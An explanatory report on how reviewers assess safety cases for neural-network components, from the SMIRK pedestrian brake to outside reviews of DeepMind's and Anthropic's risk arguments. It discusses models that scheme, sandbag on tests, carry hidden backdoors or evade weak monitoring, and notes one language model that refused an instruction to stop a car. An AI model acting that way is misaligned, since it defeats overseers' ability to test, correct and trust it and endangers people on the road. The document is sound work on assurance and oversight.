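Tests of the whole system don't necessarily close the gap either. In one SMIRK scenario, a woman 20 m away runs towards a car travelling at 16 m/s. The car brakes at the first opportunity but still hits her at 15.99 m/s. The scenario counts as a pass because the criterion is that SMIRK starts braking. Perhaps no brake could have prevented the collision, but a reviewer who saw only the list of passes wouldn't know it had happened.

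### Reading the weights

SMIRK's pedestrian detector has 191 layers and about 7.5 million parameters, or weights, which training adjusts until the network gives good answers. A reviewer of ordinary code can ask why a programmer chose each threshold, but nobody chose the individual weights, and no single weight represents a wheelchair or a child.

Code coverage, the share of a program that the tests have run, also loses most of its meaning for a neural network. In ordinary code, an unexecuted branch is a sign that the tests missed some condition. A network performs much the same arithmetic on every image, so one picture of an empty road can run nearly all the code. Researchers have instead tried counting how many of the network's artificial neurons the tests activate. But nobody has specified what each neuron is for, so a reviewer can't say what activating it has tested.

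In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) studied how an independent assessor could examine a network that estimates a car battery's charge. They conclude that an assessor cannot use inspection or formal methods to establish whether most such models meet their safety requirements. Formal methods can still help with narrower questions. Hawkins uses a tool that combines testing with formal verification to find out how much haze the sign detector tolerates. The result is useful, but it depends on someone having labelled the signs correctly and chosen a realistic kind of haze.

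Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a network. Skoglund and colleagues include interpretability techniques among their test methods because these techniques can make decisions partly transparent and reveal weaknesses or biases. One common technique produces a heat map of the pixels that most affected the network's answer. If the map for SMIRK highlighted the edge of the road, where its simulated pedestrians often start walking, a reviewer would have good reason to ask for tests with people in other places.

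The reverse inference is much weaker. A heat map centred on the pedestrian doesn't show that the network would recognise her in different clothes, and a few convincing maps could give a reviewer the false reassurance that Rae and Alexander call probative blindness. Some researchers now want to use large language models in vehicle control, but *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) reports that attempts to improve these models' interpretability have had "generally limited success". Interpretability methods can't currently show that an argument has no defeaters, though they can help a reviewer find them.

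### How many clean tests are enough?

The reviewer has little to check besides the tests, so the reviewer needs to know exactly what the tests prove. If the brake fails in a fraction p of encounters with pedestrians, and the encounters are independent, the chance of n encounters in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ.

To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the team needs so many clean tests that a brake with exactly that failure rate would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

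(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

So the team needs about 30,000 trials. For small failure rates, the answer is always close to 3/p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 to about 47,400. The same arithmetic applies to ordinary software, but a reviewer of ordinary software can also read the code. For a neural network, the reviewer has to rely almost entirely on the tests, and three common problems make them weaker evidence than they appear.

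#### Correlated frames

SMIRK's verification set, which the developers kept separate from the training data, has 208,884 images. They come from only 1,888 simulated runs, each with about 110 images taken a tenth of a second apart. A network that recognises a person in one image will usually recognise the same person in the next, so the second image adds little evidence.

Statisticians often estimate the effective number of independent trials as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where N is the number of images, m is the number in each run, and ρ is the correlation between images from the same run. The table applies this formula to 30,000 images in runs of 110, with no failures.

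| Correlation within a run | Effective trials | Failure rate ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | about 2,500 | about 1 in 840 |
| 0.5 | about 540 | about 1 in 180 |
| 1 | about 270 | about 1 in 90 |

The runs also resemble each other because SMIRK's verification set uses only three pedestrian figures, each performing the same 616 scripted movements. If a team drew three people at random and the network recognised all of them, the team could conclude with 95% confidence only that the network fails for at most 63% of people (1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63). Adding more images of the same three people would not lower that limit.

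#### Reused test sets

Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a network, each with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 encounters. Any one version has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A team that reported only the successful version would appear to have strong evidence.

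Hawkins describes testing many candidate networks, choosing among those that pass, and then checking the chosen network on a separate test set of images created by people outside the development team. This is good practice, but it works properly only once. If the network fails and the team retrains it and tests it again on the same images, those images have become part of the selection. A reviewer should therefore ask how many times the team has used the separate test set.

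#### Changed conditions

The 95% bound applies only to conditions like those in the tests. Dong and colleagues therefore start from an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input will occur in use. Suppose the brake misses 1 in 10,000 ordinary pedestrians but 1 in 100 road workers. If 1 in 1,000 people in the tests is a road worker, the overall miss rate is about 1 in 9,000. Near roadworks, where 1 in 10 people might be a road worker, the miss rate rises to about 1 in 900, though the network hasn't changed.

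### The road worker in SMIRK's results

SMIRK's published results show something similar. The three figures in the verification images are a woman in business clothes, a boy and a male road worker. The network alone missed 0.18% of pedestrians within 50 m. The anomaly detector raised the miss rate to 3.2%, which is still well under the 7% limit, so the argument passes.

The results for each figure, at all distances, are less reassuring.

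| Figure | Images missed by the network alone | Images missed with the anomaly detector | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 | 13 |
| Boy | 4,126 | 4,329 | 203 |
| Road worker | 54 | 2,600 | 2,546 |

Most misses of the boy were at more than 80 m, outside the range the requirements cover. But all 2,762 extra misses were within 50 m, and 92% of them were of the road worker. He accounts for about a third of the 92,592 images at that distance, so the complete system missed him in about 8% of his images, which is over the limit. Borg and colleagues checked the results for the boy separately against the requirements and found that they passed, but did not report the same check for the road worker.

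The anomaly detector probably treated the road worker as unfamiliar because none of the three figures in the training images wore work clothes. This could matter a lot in use, because once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it whatever later images show. All four basic driving scenarios with the road worker ended without a collision, but four successes are very little evidence.

The limit for five-image sequences is 1% in the requirement but 3% in the results. This mismatch made no difference in the internal tests. On the verification images, however, the network and anomaly detector together scored 2.3%, which is within the 3% limit but over the 1% limit.

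Engineers who had not helped develop the network led this verification and concluded that the network met every requirement. Any product's safety case could contain a wrong limit, but the reviewer of a network has few other places where the error might show up. Both problems were visible in published tables, and a reader could find them by comparing several pages of numbers, without any knowledge of neural networks.

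### German roads, another camera and a truck

The BSI example is an illustration that covers only one pass through the development process, so it would be unfair to judge it as a finished safety case. It is useful because Hawkins states how the developers met each data requirement. For almost every requirement, someone had to decide that two things were similar enough.

| Step | Support in the example | What the reviewer has to judge |
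|---|---|---|
| The images represent UK roads | About 52,000 images from Germany, without the signs that don't apply in the UK | Whether it matters that Germans drive on the right and the surroundings differ |
| The images match the car's camera | A different camera with the same resolution and "comparable" performance | Which differences between cameras affect the network |
| The data include enough rain | Synthetic images, partly from generative AI, with random checks | Whether artificial rain misleads the network in the same way as real rain |
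| The sign types are balanced | Rare wildlife warnings merged into one class, and some speed signs left out | Whether the car needs to tell the merged signs apart |
| The starting weights are suitable | Weights from an autonomous truck that saw "sufficiently similar" scenes | Whether the truck's network had weaknesses that further training left in place |
| The network copes with fog as well as a competent driver | A score of at least 0.90 up to level 0.5 on a haze scale | How much a driver can see at that level of haze |

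None of these decisions is obviously wrong, and engineers make similar ones about ordinary products. But a brake engineer who reuses a truck valve can compare pressures and temperatures with the valve's rated limits, and nobody has an equivalent data sheet for a learned component's weights. A reviewer can confirm that the developers recorded a reason for each choice without being able to tell whether the reason is good, and six plausible reasons together can look like a strong argument.

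### Flaws that someone has hidden

A malicious supplier could also plant a backdoor, a flaw that leaves a network working normally until someone makes a small secret change to its input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that reviewers cannot always find such flaws.

One of their results applies when the reviewer can run the model but can't look inside. A malicious trainer can then alter any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) so that no efficient method can find a single input on which the original and altered versions differ. The altered version therefore performs just as well in ordinary tests. Another result applies even if the reviewer has all the weights and training data. The trainer follows the normal procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses, and no efficient method can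 tell the altered model from a clean one.

The theorem assumes that the trainer is malicious and that the reviewer can use only methods whose running time stays manageable as the model grows. The proofs also assume that certain mathematical problems used in cryptography are hard to solve, and the guarantee would no longer hold if someone found a fast solution. The full-access result covers only specific, fairly simple training methods, so it is not a proof about SMIRK's much deeper network. The theorem also does not show how often suppliers act maliciously.

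Later work has narrowed the problem. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Their proofs require the correct answers to follow fairly simple mathematical patterns, which is unlikely for photographs of pedestrians. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a flaw planted only through the labels on training examples can't stay hidden from a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used, because that defender can reconstruct the secret condition that triggers it. But a reviewer who suspects nothing is unlikely to have examples that trigger the flaw.

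A reviewer who accepts the theorem can't rule out sabotage from test scores. She has to ask who trained the network, who controlled the process, and where any reused weights came from. A safety reviewer may never ask these questions, because ISO 21448 excludes deliberate attacks and SMIRK's safety case leaves out security for that reason.

### Retraining

Suppose cars with automatic pedestrian braking keep stopping for deer. In ordinary code, an engineer might add a rule about deer, and the reviewer could trace which other functions use it. With a network, the team adds deer images and retrains it, which can change any of the 7.5 million weights. The new version might no longer brake for deer but also miss people who are bending down, and its overall score could stay the same.

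Much of the old safety case would still look valid after the network was retrained. The hazard analysis and most of the requirements would still apply, but the test results would be for the previous version. Developers would also need to recheck some settings. For example, SMIRK treats an object as a pedestrian if the network's confidence is above 0.448, a value the developers chose from the results of one trained version. With the next version, the same threshold could cause more missed pedestrians or more ghost braking.

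Small changes to training data can have unintended effects. Feakins and colleagues cite 2023 research in which this happened when a language model was trained further on seemingly harmless material, such as mathematical symbols. They also gave the same 30 spoken driving commands to four language models, and one refused an instruction to stop. A carmaker that swapped one of these models for another could therefore not reuse the evidence for the old model, even if both scored well on general tests. It would also have little control over training, because the model's seller decides how to train it.

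### Does anyone need to understand the network?

Many engineers would reply that they can use a network safely without understanding it, by limiting what it controls, backing it up with other sensors and testing the result. BMW used a version of this argument to get a Level 3 system approved.

Werling and colleagues give the example of a car that stops if at least two of three sensors (a camera, a radar and a laser scanner) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Allowing for the small sample, the estimated failure rates are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 successful stops, or about 100 times as much data.

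The reviewer can examine this argument without inspecting the inside of the network, but the argument depends heavily on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. If one encounter in 10,000 makes two sensors fail at once, perhaps because of heavy spray, the true failure rate is about ten times higher than the rate calculated under that assumption. A set of 1,000 encounters would probably contain no such case. Werling and colleagues state that their first analysis assumes independence, and they examine dependent failures separately, as any reviewer of such a system should.

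Adding components doesn't always increase protection, either. SMIRK brakes only if all its checks agree, so each added check is another way for it to miss a pedestrian, as the road worker's results show.

Another option is to put a simple monitor around the network. The battery system in Skoglund and colleagues' study has a conventional monitor that uses voltage and temperature to override a dangerous charge estimate. Werling and colleagues describe a lane-keeping system with a fixed limit on steering force, so that the driver can correct most errors. Skoglund and colleagues warn that safety can depend entirely on a monitor only if the monitor can intervene in every kind of failure. An engineer could make ghost braking less dangerous by limiting how hard or how long the pedestrian brake operates, but a monitor that caught pedestrians the network missed would have to recognise pedestrians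 itself.

Restricted conditions also make the job easier. BMW's system drives only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h, where pedestrians are rare. With an emergency brake, the driver can also still stop the car, so a missed pedestrian usually leaves no one worse off than in a car without the system. The argument then mainly needs to show that the brake doesn't create new dangers, and a reviewer could accept it on much less evidence than she would need for a driverless shuttle.

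However, whatever enforces those conditions may be another learned component. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, examine a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. A learned perception component helps decide whether the road is suitable, and if it is wrong, the driver may let go when she needs to steer. In their hazard analysis, they assign the function no ASIL because the driver remains responsible. They report that developers often leave such components out of rigorous safety evaluation, and ISO 26262 doesn't require an independent functional safety assessment for them.

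## What have outside reviews of arguments about AI systems found?

Carmakers don't have to publish their safety cases or the reviews of them, so there is little public record of how reviewers handle learned components. Developers of large AI models have published more. Since October 2025, outside reviewers have reported on written safety arguments from two leading developers, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These arguments concern whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which is a very different question from whether a car brakes in time, but the reviewer's job is much the same. The reviewers found serious gaps, even in arguments whose conclusions they thought were probably true.

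### DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, DeepMind published a safety case claiming that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument has two steps. First, to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and of the setting it runs in) and the stealth of a highly skilled human. Second, DeepMind's tests suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both. The conclusion follows if both steps hold, so a reviewer can challenge either one.

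*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reviews DeepMind's safety case using Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby developed. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. DeepMind clarified the top-level claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers worked from published documents.

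The team's most basic objection was that the safety case never defines "severe harm". In a separate paper, DeepMind had left the threshold for society to decide. The reviewers couldn't assess a claim without knowing what it ruled out, so they defined severe harm themselves as a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or causes thousands of casualties.

The team also couldn't tell what system the case covered. It might be the language model alone, or the model with tools, long-term memory and safeguards around it. The case applies to "internal deployment", which could mean use by DeepMind's own staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom work on Search, Android and Chrome. The team used the three factors behind an ASIL to judge how much rigour the case needed. Severity was high by definition, controllability was uncertain, and exposure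 depended on what "internal deployment" meant.

Barrett and colleagues next examined the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The safety case labels the support for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph drawing the analogy.

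They offered two counter-examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got through ordinary controls without anyone needing to hide anything.

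The CrowdStrike example is strong. The Knight Capital example is weaker because the company's loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, so it shows only that the same thing can happen on a smaller scale. DeepMind could also reply that both incidents happened under other companies' controls, but it would then have to explain what its own controls are and why they are better. The reviewers say the published case does not describe those controls adequately.

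The test results support less than the safety case needs. The team judged them to be moderate evidence that the model performs poorly on DeepMind's particular tests, but only weak evidence that it lacks the same abilities in real use. SMIRK's developers had a similar problem with their spheres and cones. Unlike a pedestrian detector, a language model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, and DeepMind had not ruled this out.

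### What the reviewers needed to find these problems

None of these findings required access to the model.

| Finding | What the reviewers needed |
|---|---|
| "Severe harm" has no definition | Careful reading |
| The abstract calls the model "almost certainly incapable" of such harm, while the diagram claims it "could not" cause it | Careful reading |
| The case does not define the system or where it will be used | Careful reading and some knowledge of safety cases |
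| The cited papers don't show that "basic" situational awareness is the right threshold | Reading the cited papers |
| Severe harm can happen without great stealth | Knowledge of past incidents |
| The tests say little about the model's abilities in real use | Expertise in testing AI models |

Access would have helped with the questions the team had to leave open. For example, the published case did not include a hazard analysis, which a safety engineer would expect. From outside, the team could not tell whether DeepMind had done one and kept it private or had never done one.

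At the start, a week after studying the review method, all six members separately read the case and wrote down their doubts. Between them, they noticed many of the problems that the later work set out in detail, and they could already tell that the case was incomplete. Members with more experience of AI and safety assurance noticed more. Barrett and colleagues write that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before spending more time on it.

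The reviewers credit Assurance 2.0 with bringing out important concerns, but its contribution is hard to judge because one reviewer helped to invent it and no comparison team reviewed the same case without it. Two reviewers also tried to weigh the evidence using confirmation theory, which compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. They found that this helped their thinking, but they made little direct use of the results.

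It is also unclear whether DeepMind relied on this safety case when it decided to release the model or published it mainly as research. The reviewers judged it as the basis for a decision. A research paper hardly needs a hazard log, but the CrowdStrike example would count against the argument in either case.

### A survey of 16 employees

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has had a closer relationship with the developer it reviews. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's first review of this kind, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For a later review in March 2026, Anthropic again shared passages it had removed from the public version (METR, 2026).

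METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what such access can reveal. Anthropic had claimed in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's capability tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met this threshold.

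Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, and METR found several problems with them. The most reassuring answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would all have chosen that answer, even though a 40% chance is not very low. Employees also read in the survey's opening line that Anthropic would use the survey to help rule a higher risk level in or out, and the key question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see".

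Five of the 16 had at first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, and reported that the five had been thinking of another threshold or had changed their minds. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Following up only the worrying answers can bias a result even without pressure, because nobody checks whether the reassuring answers were also misunderstandings.

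METR (2026) learned from correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five respondents had never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. METR therefore objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. Readers with only the published report could not have known that the response was missing.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly for its own reasons. It had tested the model itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It graded the reasoning for each claim separately from its agreement with the claim, so readers could see that it accepted the main conclusion but found significant problems with the argument.

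This is a sensible way to report a review, but the grades depend partly on outside evidence. METR calls a problem "critical" only if it is severe enough to make METR disagree with the conclusion, and it found none. It says that without the outside evidence, it might well have called some of the problems it did find critical. If a carmaker's safety case for a brake needed the reviewer's own tests to support its conclusion, the brake might be safe, but the safety case would be poor.

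The review led to a correction. METR expected Anthropic to make the missing answer clear, so it wrote an updated review without that objection. It published the update alongside the original, so readers can still see what was wrong with the first version.

### Anthropic's misalignment argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a much more elaborate argument about misalignment, with eight main claims. These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely to affect all of a model's behaviour, that safeguards would probably stop some kinds of harm, and that the "threat modeling is sufficient". The report also has a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment", which can hardly count as independent because Claude is the family of models under assessment.

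Three METR researchers reviewed the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They describe their work as "relatively lightweight". They had only the internal version of the report, so they could check Anthropic's reasoning but not the records behind it.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk from its models was low as of July 2026. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

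A reviewer may agree with a safety argument for a reason that won't hold for the next version of the system. Suppose a reviewer agrees that a carmaker's brake is safe, but only because the car can't go faster than 20 km/h. The carmaker will need a new argument for next year's faster model. Similarly, METR's agreement depends most on something close to the first of Anthropic's eight claims, and the first limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Barrett and colleagues made a related criticism of DeepMind. The safety case relies on a model lacking certain abilities, but the developer is working to strengthen some of them, such as situational awareness and planning, because they make a model more useful.

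The material Anthropic withheld from the public also affected the verdict. Examples in the internal report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### Closer access and more redactions

Anthropic then gave METR far more access. It announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, according to a Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). The six also got company computers and a place to work, and Anthropic gave up any veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

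METR had extensive internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also thought the August report had understated how much AI was accelerating research at the company. METR was more critical on that point than in its earlier review of the same subject, which may be because it had better access, though the models had also improved in the meantime.

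METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to the review, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

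That table is better than silent redaction, but readers can't use it to check the judgement. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain about it. Another competent reviewer might have interpreted the same evidence differently, as the two readers of the EUROCONTROL safety cases did, but outsiders have no way to find out.

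### Audits of driverless vehicles

Driverless vehicle companies such as Waymo (robotaxis) and Aurora (trucks) have also commissioned outside audits. What an audit establishes depends on its scope, which the company normally negotiates with the auditor it pays. For example, an independent assessor under UL 4600 mainly checks completeness and traceability.

An auditor of that kind would probably have objected that DeepMind didn't define "severe harm" or describe the system, but would not necessarily have asked whether the premise about stealth was true. So an announcement that a robotaxi's safety case passed an audit doesn't by itself show that anyone outside the company examined the learned driving software. It is worth checking whether the auditor looked at the training data and test results, or only at the company's procedures for producing them.

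### Who could have stopped a release?

| Review | What the reviewers saw | Time | Scope | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's safety case, April 2026 | Published documents | About four person-months | The whole argument | Could comment on a draft |
| Anthropic's February report, automated research | The report, survey questions, summaries of internal monitoring and answers to questions | About seven weeks from first documents to final draft | One section | Could redact or veto |
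| Anthropic's August report, misalignment | The internal version of the report | "Relatively lightweight" | One section | Could redact or veto |
| Anthropic's August report, automated research | The private version and extensive internal data | Published about three months after the report | One section | Could redact, but METR could disclose this |

All four reviews came after the models were in use, at least inside the company, so none could have delayed a release. A European type-approval authority can refuse to approve an automated car, but these reviewers could only publish an unfavourable opinion, and until recently METR needed Anthropic's permission even to do that.

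Because Anthropic held a veto, METR did not have what IEEE calls managerial independence. Anthropic did not use the veto on the reviews in the table, and METR reports no redactions to the two that were subject to it. But the table covers only published reviews, so it would not show one that had been vetoed. For the February report, Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way. This gave METR partial protection, because people would have known to ask why if the review had never appeared.

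In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a blog post published in the following days. He argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. To support the second point, he quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He thinks an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

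The access that began in October partly addresses this, since reviewers who can search internal records depend less on what the company chooses to send them. It doesn't give them the authority of a bank supervisor, whom the bank can't dismiss. METR has published criticisms despite the social ties, but a reviewer without those ties might have been harsher.

### The flaws these reviews missed

Nobody knows how many flaws these reviewers missed. Estimating that from overlapping findings, as was done for the EUROCONTROL cases, would require two sets of reviewers to examine the same argument separately, but METR's October and November reviews covered different sections of Anthropic's report. DeepMind's six reviewers each read the case alone at first, but they had all just studied the same method, so they may have tended to overlook the same things.

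A review can lose track of problems its own team has noticed. At the end of their project, Barrett and colleagues went back to their first lists of doubts and found a few significant ones, noted in the first weeks, that they had run out of time to develop in the structured review. One was that DeepMind treats scheming as something a model either can or cannot do, when a model might be able to do it partly or some of the time. Another was that a model needs no stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.

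Omissions are hard to detect in arguments about AI systems. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. She also argues that companies seldom make structured claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or disprove. If a reviewer misses a flaw in the safety argument for a pedestrian-braking system, crash records may eventually expose it. AI developers' arguments are mostly about catastrophes that have never happened, so several years without one would be only weak evidence that the reviews were good.

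## Which changes to review could catch more weaknesses in learned components?

Nobody appears to have run a trial that gives only some reviewers of a learned component a new tool or right, so the evidence for each proposed change is indirect. Letting reviewers run tests that the developer hasn't seen looks the most promising, because the results don't depend on how persuasive the safety argument is. A simple monitor around the network also helps by leaving reviewers with less to catch. Confidence scores and reviews by language models have weaker support so far.

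### Tests the developer has not seen

In held-back testing, the reviewer collects images or designs driving scenarios, keeps them secret and runs the finished network on them. Developers can't tune a network to images they have never seen, and the reviewer may think of people and situations that the developers forgot.

A reviewer of the pedestrian brake could first test it with people missing from the developers' specification, such as girls and wheelchair users, then add deer and a low sun. If the brake failed for one of these people, the failure would not violate a requirement, but it would show the reviewer that the requirements were too narrow for a real road.

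Targeted tests also need far fewer trials than random ones. Suppose the brake misses 1 in 10 road workers, and 1 in 1,000 pedestrians is a road worker. A reviewer who samples pedestrians at random needs about 30,000 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing the brake miss a road worker. If she tests only road workers, she needs 29, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. Each encounter has to involve a different person in a different situation. She also can't use the result to estimate how often the brake fails overall, because she chose a difficult group.

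The simulated braking system SMIRK provides some evidence for this approach. Its anomaly detector added few missed pedestrians in the internal tests, but its trouble with the road worker appeared in the separate verification images. The network still passed, so new images help little unless someone also checks the results for each type of person against the limit.

Held-back images become much less useful as a test once the developers have retrained the network in response to them. The reviewer can slow this down by preparing several sealed batches, telling the developers what kind of person the network missed without showing them the images, and opening a new batch for the next version. She also needs a simulator of her own or real photographs, because a shared simulator could mislead both sides. ISO 26262 doesn't require reviewers to run their own tests.

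### Putting a number on confidence

Numerical confidence methods combine a reviewer's scores into one figure for the top claim, which should help the reviewer see how much a weak step in the argument matters.

Suppose she is 95% confident in four of the brake's five sub-claims, but only 10% confident in the one about monitoring, because the test objects were all spheres and cones. Her overall confidence depends heavily on the formula used to combine these figures.

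| Rule for combining the scores | Calculation | Confidence in the top claim |
|---|---|---|
| All five must be true, and they are independent | 0.95⁴ × 0.10 | 8% |
| The argument is as strong as its weakest sub-claim | Lowest of the five | 10% |
| Each sub-claim counts equally | (4 × 0.95 + 0.10) / 5 | 78% |

Some methods let the user adjust the formula. In one that Diemert and Weber describe, the user sets how much confidence in the top claim should fall if a particular sub-claim is false, and how much doubt would remain even if every sub-claim were true. If the reviewer decides that a monitoring failure would only halve her confidence and sets the remaining doubt at 5%, the first rule gives 43% instead of 8%.

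Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve published methods. Where possible, they slightly changed the example that a method's inventors had used and recalculated the score. Nine methods gave implausible results. The other three had no worked example suitable for this test. The first two rows below come from one method and the third from another.

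| Change to the example | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| The proof that one of 21 hazards is gone turns out to be almost worthless | 0.801 | 0.765 |
| With that proof still worthless, the analyst relabels 19 other hazards as a single hazard | 0.765 | 0.079 |
| Confidence that the list of hazards is complete falls from 99.9% to 0.1% | 90.0% | 86.4% |

In the first row, one hazard may be uncontrolled, but the method still rates the argument as acceptable because twenty others are handled well. In the second, the score falls sharply even though neither the system nor the evidence has changed. In the third, the method implies that someone who completely distrusts the hazard analysis should still be 86% confident that the system is safe.

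Another method rates a hazard log on whether a different person verified it and whether information is available on the staff's competence. Graydon and Holloway imagine two incompetent engineers, one of whom verifies the other's hazard log. Their long record of incompetence counts as information on competence, so the log would earn a very high score.

Evidence for these methods is limited. In one experiment with 31 master's students, a method's results differed from the students' ratings by about one step on a five-point scale, roughly as much as the students' own ratings differed when they rated the same argument twice. The researchers may have used the same data to set up the method and to test it. In a survey about another method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but none of them had data on whether it did.

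The methods also take a lot of work. For an argument of about 350 elements, Diemert and Weber estimate that a user would make between 390 and 735 decisions, depending on the method, if software supplied sensible defaults for four steps in five. Without defaults, the range is 971 to 10,141. Their own method, Certus, requires the fewest decisions with defaults and the most without them. Diemert works for a company that sells software for managing safety cases.

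Scores may still help two reviewers find the steps on which they disagree. But using a single figure to decide whether to release a car could do harm, because 78% looks more precise than "I have doubts about the monitoring".

### Language models as reviewers

Practitioners interviewed in 2018 said their biggest difficulty was the size of safety cases, and a language model can read a long one in minutes. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested how well four models from 2024 and 2025 could review four published safety and security cases in *LLMs as Judges*. The cases had at most 76 elements each and included one for part of Baidu's self-driving software and one for a pump that gives patients pain relief.

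Each model applied the four steps of the SCSC review procedure separately. Yu and colleagues tried three sets of instructions and ran every combination five times, which gave 960 reviews. One researcher then rated each review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for how informative, coherent and useful it was. The table shows the average of the three ratings.

| Model | Basic instructions | Step-by-step instructions and a worked example |
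|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.53 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 1.95 |

The models were more useful for checking structure than for criticising substance. With the fullest instructions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.9 for usefulness (lower is better) when it checked the structure of the arguments, and 3.0 when it looked for reasons to doubt the conclusions. All four models sometimes missed unsupported claims and sometimes reported problems that did not exist. In the pump's safety case, for example, two claims had the label G3 and only one lacked evidence, but Gemini marked both as unsupported.

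The models also graded the safety cases, and their grades agreed about as often as expected by chance. But the study can't show what share of the flaws the models found, because Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of flaws to compare with the reviews.

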